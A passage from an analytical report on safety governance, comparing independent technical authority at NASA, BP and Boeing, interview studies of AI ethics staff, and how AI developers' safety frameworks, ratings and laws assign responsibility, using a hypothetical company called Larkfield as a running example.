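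These comparisons show that organisations with independent technical authority can have excellent records. They are weaker evidence that the authority produced those records, because the same organisations also had strict rules, long-serving leaders and intensive training, and because the board chose them for their success. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* describes a congressional hearing on these organisational models. The witnesses were the board's chairman and senior people from the Navy, Naval Reactors, the Aerospace Corporation and the chemicals company DuPont. None represented an organisation that had a similar authority and still suffered a disaster. The same lack of evidence from failures weakens the argument by some former AI staff that developers should copy nuclear and aviation practice.

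The Navy lost a second nuclear submarine, USS Scorpion, in 1968, five years after SUBSAFE began. The programme's supporters leave Scorpion out of its safety record because the Navy had not yet certified the submarine. That is reasonable, but the loss also shows that a safety programme can take years to reach everything it is meant to cover.

### How NASA built its technical authority and then altered it

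NASA first gave the authority to individuals. The administrator delegated it to the chief engineer, who issued "warrants" to experienced specialists. Some warrants covered a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, and others covered an engineering discipline across the agency. The holders drew on a central fund and did not report to programme managers. On matters of human safety they had the same authority as a programme manager, and disputes went up to headquarters. Each holder relied on a network of trusted colleagues across NASA for information. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center to do independent tests and analysis (NASA, 2004). The center gave critics of a programme some of the technical resources that the safety staff had lacked in 2003.

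Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported private complaints about how long the warrant holders were taking to evaluate the risks of the first flight after Columbia. Wayne Hale, who chaired the team managing shuttle missions, said publicly that they were providing a serious independent evaluation and would probably help to keep the programme on track. Complaints about delay suggest that a checking function is doing something, but they don't show that the delay improved safety.

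Within about a year NASA began to dismantle this arrangement. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, moved the authority from individual warrant holders to the field centres' ordinary engineering departments. Those departments already had the experts and did the work, so responsibility for technical decisions would be clearer. Under Griffin's scheme, the technical authority certifies that the requirements are good enough for safe flight, the programme manager certifies that the programme has met them, and the safety organisation certifies that the manager has complied. The programme manager cannot change the safety requirements. The engineering and programme chains of command meet only at the administrator's office.

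This brought authority closer to the work but made it somewhat less independent. The board had asked for an arrangement closer to headquarters. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that people with this authority still receive their funding independently of any programme, but in most cases it reaches them through the director of a field centre. A director whose centre does much of a programme's work has reasons to want that programme to continue, even without any power over its schedule.

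The altered version of the system outlasted the shuttle, which NASA retired in 2011. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* describes three branches, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) shows two senior councils considering options for the system, which they still called a key part of the agency's checks and balances. Few of the government reforms described earlier survived so many changes of leader. The system's place in NASA's ordinary structure probably helped, since closing it down would have meant rearranging every engineering department.

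### Starliner, twenty years later

In June 2024 two astronauts flew to the International Space Station in Starliner, a capsule Boeing built for NASA. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and the crew recovered four of them. NASA decided not to bring the astronauts home in Starliner. They spent 286 days in orbit on a trip planned for eight to ten days, and returned in a capsule made by Boeing's competitor SpaceX.

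An investigation team reported on the Starliner flight in February 2026, and NASA put the flight in its most serious category of mishap. According to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026), staff told investigators about shouting in meetings, and one said, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." Aerospace America reports that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry crews at times overrode concerns about technical problems. These accounts sound much like the ones from 2003, even though NASA had technical authorities for most of the years in between.

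The technical authorities may still have helped. In 2003 managers refused to look for damage to Columbia, whereas in 2024 NASA studied Starliner's thrusters for weeks and then chose the embarrassing option of flying its astronauts home in a capsule built by Starliner's competitor. The memory of Columbia, the second capsule and the technical authorities could each have contributed to that choice. Starliner later landed safely without a crew, but this does not make the decision wrong, just as 22 years of safe shuttle landings had not made foam harmless.

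NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in Universe Today's *Report Blames NASA and Boeing for Botched Starliner Flight Test* that the agency's "limited-touch" approach had left it without the understanding it needed to certify the spacecraft with confidence. The Columbia board had criticised something similar. In 1996 NASA handed much of the shuttle's day-to-day work, including safety checks, to a contractor, and it cut its own compulsory inspections by more than half. Even an engineer who is independent of a programme can contribute little if the knowledge is held by another company.

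This problem could grow. In its report for 2025, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the 1967 fire, listed technical authority among NASA's biggest challenges. NASA released the report a week after the Starliner findings. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that the panel also worried about service contracts that blur who is accountable for safety, and about cuts that will leave the agency with its smallest staff since 1960.

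### BP after Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers in March 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal investigative agency, urged BP to commission an independent panel to review safety at its five American refineries. James Baker, a former secretary of state, chaired the panel, which reported in January 2007.

The Baker Panel distinguished personal safety, which covers falls, vehicle accidents and similar injuries, from process safety, which covers explosions, fires and toxic leaks. BP took its improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe in both senses. Many of its employees worked on process safety, but its refining business had no senior leader dedicated to it. Refinery managers had wide discretion, and BP had not clearly defined what it expected of them on process safety.

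The panel did not have enough information to conclude that BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to save costs, but it believed that BP had not always put enough resources into process safety. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion itself, was more willing to blame cost-cutting and pressure from senior executives. The two bodies agreed on much of what had happened but differed over why, so their descriptions of the organisation deserve more weight than their explanations.

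BP accepted the panel's recommendations, including one for an independent monitor to report to its board on the refineries for at least five years. The monitor was still at work in April 2010, when a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. The rig was drilling a well for BP's exploration business, which the panel had not examined. By then BP also had a senior executive who headed safety and operations for the whole group.

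The Deepwater Horizon inquiry complicates the case for separate reporting lines. Shortly before the disaster, BP had reorganised its Gulf drilling so that engineers and operations staff answered to different managers. Investigators for the presidential commission on the spill found an e-mail, sent three days before the blowout, in which the manager of the well's operations complained that he no longer knew what he had the authority to do after this separation. The e-mail does not show that this confusion caused the blowout, but it suggests that making engineers more independent can leave people unsure who decides.

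In September 2010 BP's incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a new safety and operational risk function. Mark Bly, the existing head of safety and operations, would run it and report directly to Dudley. The function would set common standards and audit compliance with them. Its own specialists would work inside the business units and could intervene in the company's technical activities. The businesses remained responsible for operating safely. This closely resembles the arrangement that did best in Larkfield's invented numbers, which combined embedded staff with a senior reporting line. BP also added some authority to stop work.

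BP's own count of its most serious leaks and fires fell considerably over the next few years, but the company was also selling many of its operations to pay for the spill, which should have lowered the count anyway. A new chief executive later reorganised BP again, and the leadership team he named in 2020 had no separate head of safety and operational risk. Two workers died in a fire at BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in 2022. That single fire is too little evidence to conclude that the change made BP less safe, because the industry had fatal accidents before the change too.

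### Boeing's engineers and its factory

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing's board asked a committee of its own members to review how the company designed aircraft, and in September 2019 Boeing adopted the committee's main recommendations. Engineers had reported mainly to the business leaders of their aircraft programmes. They would now report through the engineering function to the chief engineer, who answered to the chief executive. A new product and services safety organisation would review safety concerns and investigate complaints of undue pressure. Its head would report to the chief engineer and to a new safety committee of the board.

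The committee worked for Boeing, the company under investigation, and Boeing published the committee's recommendations with little of the evidence behind them. Other investigators documented commercial pressure in the development of the 737 MAX, but they could not show that an engineer with a different boss would have blocked the software.

Congress then required an expert panel to review safety culture at Boeing. After more than 250 interviews, the panel reported in February 2024 that there was a disconnect between senior management and other employees. Leaders described a company committed to safety, but many staff did not understand the new safety management system or how to report a concern through it.

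The panel also looked at the Boeing employees who certify aircraft on behalf of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Boeing had changed their reporting lines, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with their work. But the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about salaries and about whom to lay off first. A company can therefore change whom an employee reports to and still leave the old manager with some influence over that employee's career. Checking for this when designing a safety team involves looking at the rules on pay and layoffs as well as the organisation chart.

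A month before the panel reported, a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew out of a new 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Nobody died. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, found in 2025 that four bolts were missing. Factory workers had opened the plug to allow a repair and closed it without the bolts, and Boeing had no record of the work. The investigators attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give manufacturing staff adequate training, guidance and oversight. They also criticised the regulator's supervision.

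The 2019 reform changed who engineers reported to, but the door plug failed because of work on a factory floor, so the accident was not a fair test of the new reporting line. BP similarly concentrated on refineries and then had a blowout at a well. Organisations tend to repair the part that has just failed, which can strengthen the safety function in one division and leave it unchanged in another. Larkfield could make the same mistake by embedding safety staff only in the team responsible for its last incident.

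Boeing says it has made progress since. AviationPros' *Boeing releases 4th annual safety report* summarises the company's 2025 account of its safety management system and the changes it made in response to the expert panel. The panel had found that Boeing's leaders and staff described the company differently, so a report from its chief safety officer can't show whether that gap has narrowed.

### What the three remedies have in common

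| | NASA from 2006 | BP from 2010 | Boeing from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the mandate | Engineers who own technical requirements, with separate safety and health branches | Specialists in safety and operational risk | The engineering function and a new safety organisation |
| Reporting line | Usually through a field centre's director to the administrator | Through the function's head to the chief executive | Through the chief engineer to the chief executive; the safety head also reports to a board committee |
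| Place of work | Engineering departments that serve the programmes | A central team and the business units | Aircraft programmes and a central safety team |
| Power to stop | Can refuse a waiver or a certificate | Can intervene in technical activities | Reviews and investigates; Boeing announced no separate veto |

All three organisations reduced the power of managers responsible for cost and schedule over the people who might object, and gave those people a way to reach senior leaders. They also kept many of these people close to the work. None relied on a separate headquarters office, which NASA had already tried in 1986. It is encouraging that organisations in different industries arrived at something like embedded staff with a senior reporting line, but they may have borrowed the idea from the same consultants and earlier inquiries, and all of them needed to show the public that they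 had changed something.

NASA, BP and Boeing differ most in how they keep their safety staff independent. NASA protects safety funding so that a programme cannot cut its critics' budgets, and it divides certification among three groups. BP's safety function reported to the chief executive, who also had to consider production and profit. This gave it a powerful sponsor, but six American banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive did badly in the financial crisis. Boeing gave its safety head a second route to the board, which would matter most if the pressure came from the chief executive.

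BP embedded safety specialists with the people running its operations. NASA and Boeing relied more on engineers who were already doing the technical work, and changed who could overrule them. An engineer who helped design a part knows it far better than a visiting specialist does, but is also more likely to trust it. NASA's separate safety certificate exists partly to guard against this bias. An AI developer that makes its research engineers responsible for safety would need a similar safeguard, such as a second group that reruns their tests.

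### Hindsight and the missing successes

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, and this affects which facts look important. Woods spoke to the Columbia board about hindsight bias in April 2003, and its members acknowledged that they were judging the foam with knowledge that the managers had lacked. More than 3,000 shuttle components could each have destroyed the vehicle, and each had a waiver in which NASA accepted the risk. Whichever component had failed, investigators would have found its waiver, and it would have looked like an ignored warning.

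Criticism from before an accident is better evidence, because the critics could not know the outcome. There is fairly good evidence of this kind against NASA's dependent safety staff, since outsiders objected to the arrangement in 1990, 1999 and 2002. In 1996, however, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the contract that moved much of the safety work out of NASA and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks.

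Studying only failures also tends to make an organisation's structure look much more dangerous than it is. NASA's safety staff depended on programme money throughout the 87 successful shuttle missions between Challenger and Columbia. The Baker Panel found weaknesses in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries, but the other four had no explosion on the scale of Texas City's. These cases do not prove that the structures were harmless. A bad structure might raise the yearly chance of a disaster from one in 200 to one in 50, and most organisations that had it would still get through any given decade safely.

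The shuttle's later record cannot settle the matter either. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights and none in the 22 that followed Columbia. If the risk per flight had stayed at 2 in 113, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been

(1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 0.68

If the reforms had halved the risk, the chance of a safe run would have been about 0.82. A safe run was likely in both cases, so having one does little to show which case is true.

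## Interviews with staff responsible for AI ethics and safety

Unlike accident investigations, which centre on an organisation's worst moment, interviews can cover ordinary working weeks. Since 2019 researchers have talked at length with people whose job is to make AI products less harmful, work that technology companies usually call AI ethics or responsible AI. Most of these interviewees dealt with problems such as bias and harmful content, and most spoke before today's leading AI developers took their present form. Their accounts therefore describe an earlier period, but safety teams still have to work out, as they did, how to change a product that belongs to someone else.

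*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) found companies unsure whether the person responsible for ethics should report to an inward-facing executive, such as the chief technical officer, or an outward-facing one, such as the chief executive or chief lawyer. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), 11 of the 26 interviewees did responsible AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. Interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) mostly had official roles but little authority, so they depended on personal influence. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) found that some companies had begun to require an ethics review before release, but even there, staff had far more control over measuring a problem than over getting it fixed.

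| Study | People interviewed | Where they worked | Date of interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17, mostly team leaders or senior staff | Companies with more than 1,000 employees and offices in California | Published in 2019 |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, of whom 21 were in the US | 19 organisations that build or use AI | Late 2019 |
| Ali and colleagues | 25, including four in machine learning outside ethics | Technology and consulting companies with about 6,000 employees or more | 2022 |
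| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26, all in the US | Eight technology companies, five serving mainly businesses and three in social media | February to July 2023 |

Interviews are a good way to learn how people win or lose influence, because the interviewees were in the meetings. But interviews can't show whether products became safer. None of the four studies measured harm from the products, and someone who lost an argument over a launch may never learn what effects the launch had.

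The samples are also one-sided. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, many of whom refused, some because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed may have been more frustrated than their colleagues, or less afraid. One of the few interviewees from outside the ethics teams, a director called Siva in the study, said he had never needed his company's fairness team because ethical problems rarely came up at such a well-managed company. However, academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

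### Reviews that come too late

Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that reviews went well when a product team consulted them while it was still deciding what to build. But teams often came to them after training the model and shortly before launch, when a serious objection meant a scramble or a missed deadline. An applied scientist who joined a high-priority product three months before release told Ahlawat and colleagues that the instruction on arrival was, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Sometimes product groups kept the release date secret, so the ethics staff could not plan for it.

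People adapt to late reviews by asking for less. One interviewee concentrated on fixes that a team could apply at the end of development, and spent little time recommending more thorough remedies such as collecting new data. Late fixes often leave the underlying problem in place. They can also cause new ones, as when one company added a list of blocked words before some public demonstrations and the list broke other systems. If Larkfield counted every such patch as a corrected hazard, its figures would greatly overstate the safety of its products.

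Many interviewees wanted leaders to require a review at the design stage. A few worked at companies that had started to do so. Product teams there completed an impact assessment at the outset, and a sensitive use then needed a committee's approval. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed hoped for compulsory reviews before new features were released. Those reviews would help only if they started early enough, since the scientist with three months to spare already worked at a company with well-defined release procedures.

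### Persuasion in place of authority

Staff with no right to be consulted have to rely on goodwill. Ayesha, a participant in the study by Ali and colleagues, had to ask engineers for help without asking too often. Dave, who worked on trust and safety, found out who had the most influence in a product team before presenting his results to it. Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product.

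These tactics often worked, but mainly with people who were already sympathetic. Ethics staff sometimes stopped dealing with indifferent teams. As a result, a company's most willing teams may get the most scrutiny, whether or not their products are the most dangerous.

The staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had tried several formal links to make cooperation less voluntary. They assigned each product team a named contact, wrote working agreements and set shared performance targets. At some companies the release review was optional at first, and ethics staff had to chase teams to take part. It became compulsory later, with leaders' support, after the reviewers had improved the process and the product teams were used to it.

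Ahlawat and colleagues concluded that senior support matters more for new procedures than for new technical tools. Two teams of engineers can agree to try a tool without asking anyone, but a company-wide review requires many managers to change their plans. Some interviewees said executives took their side in disputes over a release, while others had no such support. Morgan, a former engineer quoted by Ali and colleagues, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if that got in the way of a colleague's launch.

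A lawyer could be an even stronger ally. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any number of unhappy executives. But relying on the law narrows the work to what the law covers. Some staff saw their teams move to compliance, which left too few people for other problems. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", meaning work that survives because it also helps with compliance, product quality or containing a scandal.

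Better access didn't always lead to changes in the product. One team got its fairness measure built into the system that engineers used to test updates, but could not make anyone act on the results. A team in that position needs power to act more than it needs another regular meeting. However, many interviewees did not want to make the final decision. They thought product managers were better placed to weigh an ethical problem against a product's cost and usefulness. A team with the authority to stop a product may therefore rarely use it.

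### Goals that reward launches

An ethics owner told Metcalf and colleagues that technology companies reward employees for revenue, launches and clicks. In the study by Rakova and colleagues, employees who volunteered for ethics work struggled to fit it into their performance reviews. A product manager who delays a launch to fix a problem can therefore lose credit, and the users who benefit will never know about the fix.

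The same goals also determine who bears the burden of proof. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, worked on evidence that the platform was contributing to real-world harm. To justify slowing the spread of content, his team had to show convincingly that the company would otherwise lose more money. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and the company's data systems made such evidence hard to collect. The engineers who worried about the space shuttle Columbia's wing faced a similar burden.

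Interviewees wanted senior leaders to change the goals. Dave's advisers told him that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics one of the company's headline measures. Others favoured sharing targets with product teams or including ethics in annual appraisals.

But good measures are hard to find. When staff recommended tools for checking fairness, engineers asked whether they needed to score 80 or 85 per cent, and often nobody could tell them. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees thought misleading measures were a bigger threat than having none. Larkfield could avoid some of this difficulty by rewarding product managers for fixing agreed faults on time, which is easier to measure than safety in general.

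### Reorganisations and personal risk

James had three bosses in three months. He could not find out what his predecessors had tried, so he risked repeating it. Frequent reorganisations do particular damage to people who work through personal contacts, because they can lose years of accumulated goodwill even if the new organisation chart gives them the same rank as before. (The public record of AI developers includes several such reorganisations.)

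The people Ali and colleagues interviewed offered no specific remedy for this. The closest is a written record, which some participants in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues were compiling, of what each model did and who owned it. Several had found models that nobody fully understood because the original developers had left. A record can't replace a trusted colleague, but a newcomer can use it to find out whom to ask.

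Redundancies were a further threat. Several interviewees lost their jobs before the study or soon after it. Layoffs at one company included a senior ethics employee, and an interviewee then continued some of the work as a volunteer.

Raising objections could be risky even for staff whose job required it. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his company, but he left because he expected to discover a serious problem near a launch and have to act as a whistleblower without protection. He thought people in his position were often too junior to be responsible for such decisions. Ayesha observed that staff from marginalised groups often felt the strongest duty to speak up, and other interviewees thought these staff also faced more pressure when they did.

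Another interviewee, Sam, said that calling for more caution was risky because it was "not built into the process". This suggests that formal links, besides carrying information, can make it less risky to raise concerns. If Larkfield's rules require an engineer to report a failed test, reporting it is part of her job, and her manager has less reason to see it as disloyal. Her manager could still retaliate, as at Boeing, so the rule would also need to include some protection for her career.

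Support for a veto came mainly from a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran at a machine learning conference. Thirteen small groups discussed an imaginary AI company, and several recommended that people at many levels, from employees to board members, be able to stop a system regardless of other considerations. The participants attended because they cared about responsible AI, and none had to run a business under such a rule, so their proposal shows what people in the field wanted, not that so many vetoes would work.

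### One central team or many owners

A company still has to decide whether to give one team the mandate or divide it among functions. For *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group asked 12 experts whether a specific function should manage responsible AI. Half agreed or strongly agreed, but 11 of the 12 described a mixture of central and local management in their written answers, so they disagreed less than their votes suggest.

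Belona Sonna of AfroLeadership strongly disagreed with centralisation, arguing that sending every project through the same controls works badly for complex projects and that everyone involved in development should take part. David Hardoon, an executive at Aboitiz Data Innovation and Union Bank of the Philippines, strongly agreed with centralisation but wanted each function to put the central rules into practice. Paula Goldman of Salesforce took neither side. She thought engineering, security and legal staff needed to handle different risks, provided that somebody oversees the whole. Intel has a central council that reviews AI projects throughout their development, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins of Intel Labs recommended adding a network of advocates inside the teams.

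This near-consensus does not cover the hardest case, a disagreement between the central team and a business unit about a release. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends defining the central team's decision rights, because otherwise it will have responsibility without authority. Several panellists lead responsible AI work at their own companies, which gives them some interest in recommending a central team but also relevant experience.

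Siva objected to central review mainly because small teams can't keep auditing every product. Suppose each of Larkfield's ten safety staff can complete a review in two weeks. Together they can do 250 reviews in a working year of 50 weeks, so if Larkfield releases 1,000 updates a year, three-quarters will go out without one. The team could review only the updates that product teams flag as sensitive, but then product teams would be deciding which of their own updates need review.

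### Research from 2025 and 2026

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a similar weakness in one technology organisation that wanted all its staff to follow its responsible AI process. The researchers had planned to improve the templates, checklists and audits. After sitting in on meetings, talking to developers and formally interviewing five people, they decided that the more urgent problem was that project teams were disconnected from the process and resisted it. Better forms would have done little for people who thought the process didn't apply to them.

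*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that awareness had grown and the work had become more professional and routine, but training was still limited and organisational support uneven. The earlier complaints have therefore persisted beyond the profession's first years. The evidence is mostly Western, and only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, so little can be concluded from it about Chinese developers.

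*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), an early statistical study of senior backing, examined which conditions went with responsible practices among product managers working with generative AI. With leadership commitment, the odds of each practice were between 1.94 and 4.42 times as high as with no favourable conditions. If half of managers would follow a practice without any such conditions, those ratios imply that between 66 and 82 per cent would do so with committed leaders. Written principles and policies also went with every practice. The paper did not report the same consistent result for incentives, which fits poorly with the accounts of interviewees who blamed bonuses and targets. Companies with committed leaders may also hire more careful managers, who may be more likely to notice that commitment, so self-selection may explain part of the link with leadership.

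Only two of the 161 studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues used controlled experiments. Companies could produce better evidence from their own records. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a company approves an update that exceeds the limit on a bias measure. Larkfield could do the same for its safety tests and see whether the number falls after it changes who the safety team reports to.

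## What safety frameworks, laws and proposals say about who is responsible

Many of the ethics staff in those interviews wanted a written rule on who reviews a product and when. The leading AI developers now publish such rules for the most severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Twelve companies have published the safety frameworks they promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to rely on them.

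### What five developers have written down

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are fairly explicit about who does what. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the 2025 versions of the Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks were much vaguer on this point.

| Developer and date of text | Who assesses risk | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the board sees |
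|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts, who draft a risk report | Other staff and usually trusted outsiders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and a separate trust, but only in one kind of case | The report, the decision and the internal feedback, after approval |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The process, and any reports the committee requires |
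| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No named risk owner | No named body | An "appropriate governance function" | Nobody specified | No board committee described |
| Meta, February 2025 | No clear risk owner | Leaders from several disciplines, and outside experts where relevant | A leadership team | Nobody specified | No board committee described |
| xAI, August 2025 | Risk owners only partly described | Nobody specified | Unclear | Nobody specified | No reporting described |

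Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives an unusual amount of power to one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer puts the policy into practice, approves relevant decisions on developing and releasing models, checks major contracts against the policy and interprets it in unclear cases. The officer also checks whether the work has enough resources. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models, and the chief executive and the officer together make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for release.

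On paper, this gives the officer a share of the authority to stop releases. But Anthropic does not say what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, who appoints the officer or who sets the officer's pay. If the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses to approve a release, the officer has less power than the wording suggests. The post is also not fully independent by the Institute of Internal Auditors' standard, because the officer approves releases.

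The officer also receives staff complaints that Anthropic has broken its own policy. Staff can go to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must also receive it. The board gets a quarterly update on complaints, whether or not Anthropic has found them justified.

The two executives usually make a decision before Anthropic's directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of it. The Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Both bodies must approve a decision that relies heavily on an argument about marginal risk, meaning that Anthropic's models add little danger given what competitors' models can already do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* described the original rule as covering decisions based partly on such an argument. The July 2026 text applies the rule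 where the argument plays a "major role", which sounds narrower. A second approval makes sense because a company is most likely to use this argument when it fears falling behind. But Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether the role was major, and the people best placed to judge that are the two executives who want to proceed.

Anthropic has changed the policy often, and the July text was the fifth version of 2026. The version history, Anthropic (2026), shows that an April revision let the trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

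OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, or decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can then reverse the decision. This is a stronger formal power than Anthropic's directors ordinarily have, but it is useful only if the committee hears of a dispute in time, which may not happen if directors have to ask for reports and nobody has told them about the dispute.

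These roles may soon change. OpenAI last updated the framework on 15 April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). In August 2026 it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and Europe. It accompanies an older framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach when announcing the new document. The new document assigns responsibility mainly to legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the European code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee severe risks for European purposes. Regulators can therefore tell which company to pursue, but engineers have to consult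 the older framework to find out who decides how to respond to a worrying test result.

OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in who controls the rules. Under the companion document, changes to OpenAI's rules can come from the Safety Advisory Group, several senior safety, security and legal staff, or executive leadership, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents important changes to the board committee and the Irish directors "for oversight", whereas Anthropic needs its board's approval to change its policy. Larkfield's safety lead would want to know which arrangement applied, because a chief executive who can't overrule her under the present rules might be able to change those rules.

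An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils with a role in reviewing risk, two within Google DeepMind and one at Google. The September 2025 version referred only to an appropriate governance function. The councils may still do the same work, but an outsider can no longer use the framework to check whether the right people made a decision.

### What the framework scores measure

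Stelling and colleagues worked mostly at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored all 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Decision-making makes up 25 per cent of the governance score; advice and challenge, audit, and board oversight make up 20 per cent each; risk culture makes up 10 per cent; and transparency makes up 5 per cent.

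The weights treat different safety posts very differently. Internal audit is one of two equal criteria for audit, so it makes up 10 per cent of the governance score and 2.5 per cent of the total. Having an executive risk officer is one of six equal criteria for advice and challenge, which gives it

25% × 20% × 1/6 ≈ 0.8%

of the total. A company that created a well-resourced risk officer where none had existed would gain less than one point overall from that criterion. An equally good internal audit function would earn three times as much.

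| | Executive risk officer | Central risk function | Internal audit | Board risk committee | Governance as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 35% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| Median of all 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Anthropic and OpenAI led these five for different reasons. Anthropic had a named officer, though Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belonged to the first line or the second. OpenAI had a strong board committee and scored 90 per cent for its Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic still scored higher on oversight as a whole, with 50 per cent to OpenAI's 45, because half of that score depended on having another body outside the board. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on that half because of the trust,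 and OpenAI scored zero.

Some smaller developers did better on particular points. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 per cent for a management risk committee, while none of the other 11 developers exceeded 25 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Naver, a South Korean company, matched OpenAI's 90 per cent for board oversight, although its whole framework scored 10 per cent. A developer that adopted the best written practice on every governance criterion would score 75 per cent, so most of the gap reflects rules that other companies have already written.

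However, the assessment measures what companies write, not what they do. A company can score low despite good internal practice if its framework is short, or score high by publishing detailed promises that it ignores. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits) despite having promised to share its evaluation results. They also scored whether a process exists in writing without judging how well it was designed.

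Another rating shows how much this choice matters. AI Lab Watch, which looks at companies' wider behaviour, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues gave them 20 and 21 per cent. Meta scored higher because its framework was more explicit about how harm could occur and about monitoring models after release. Both ratings could be right, since they measure different things.

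Anthropic's score is also out of date, because it is based on a policy from May 2025. The newer version gives staff more ways to report violations and the trust more power over outside reviews, but it drops a promise to pause development regardless of what competitors do. With these changes, the governance score might rise while the policy as a whole became weaker.

The 65 criteria also include none devoted to who decides safety staff's pay and promotion, which worried the Boeing panel. A company could therefore get a high governance score even if its head of product decides whether members of the safety team are promoted.

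### What the laws require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most extensive requirements on organisational structure. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and signing the code is one way to show that they do. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that the code's eighth commitment requires a signatory to decide and document who checks whether its risk processes are adequate. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body.

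The commitment divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code presumes that a company has allocated these duties properly if, among other things, an executive who does not run research or product development is in charge of support and monitoring. This arrangement is close to the three lines model. It would rule out putting Larkfield's safety team under the head of product, but would still allow the executive in charge to report to a chief executive who wants the launch. A company can meet the commitment without a conventional internal audit department if someone does equivalent work.

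Signing the code is optional, but the code still has some legal force. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their internal governance, including for models they use only internally. It does not specify a reporting line or require a named safety officer or an audit. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns and regularly update directors on the concerns raised, which gives the board one source of information besides the executives.

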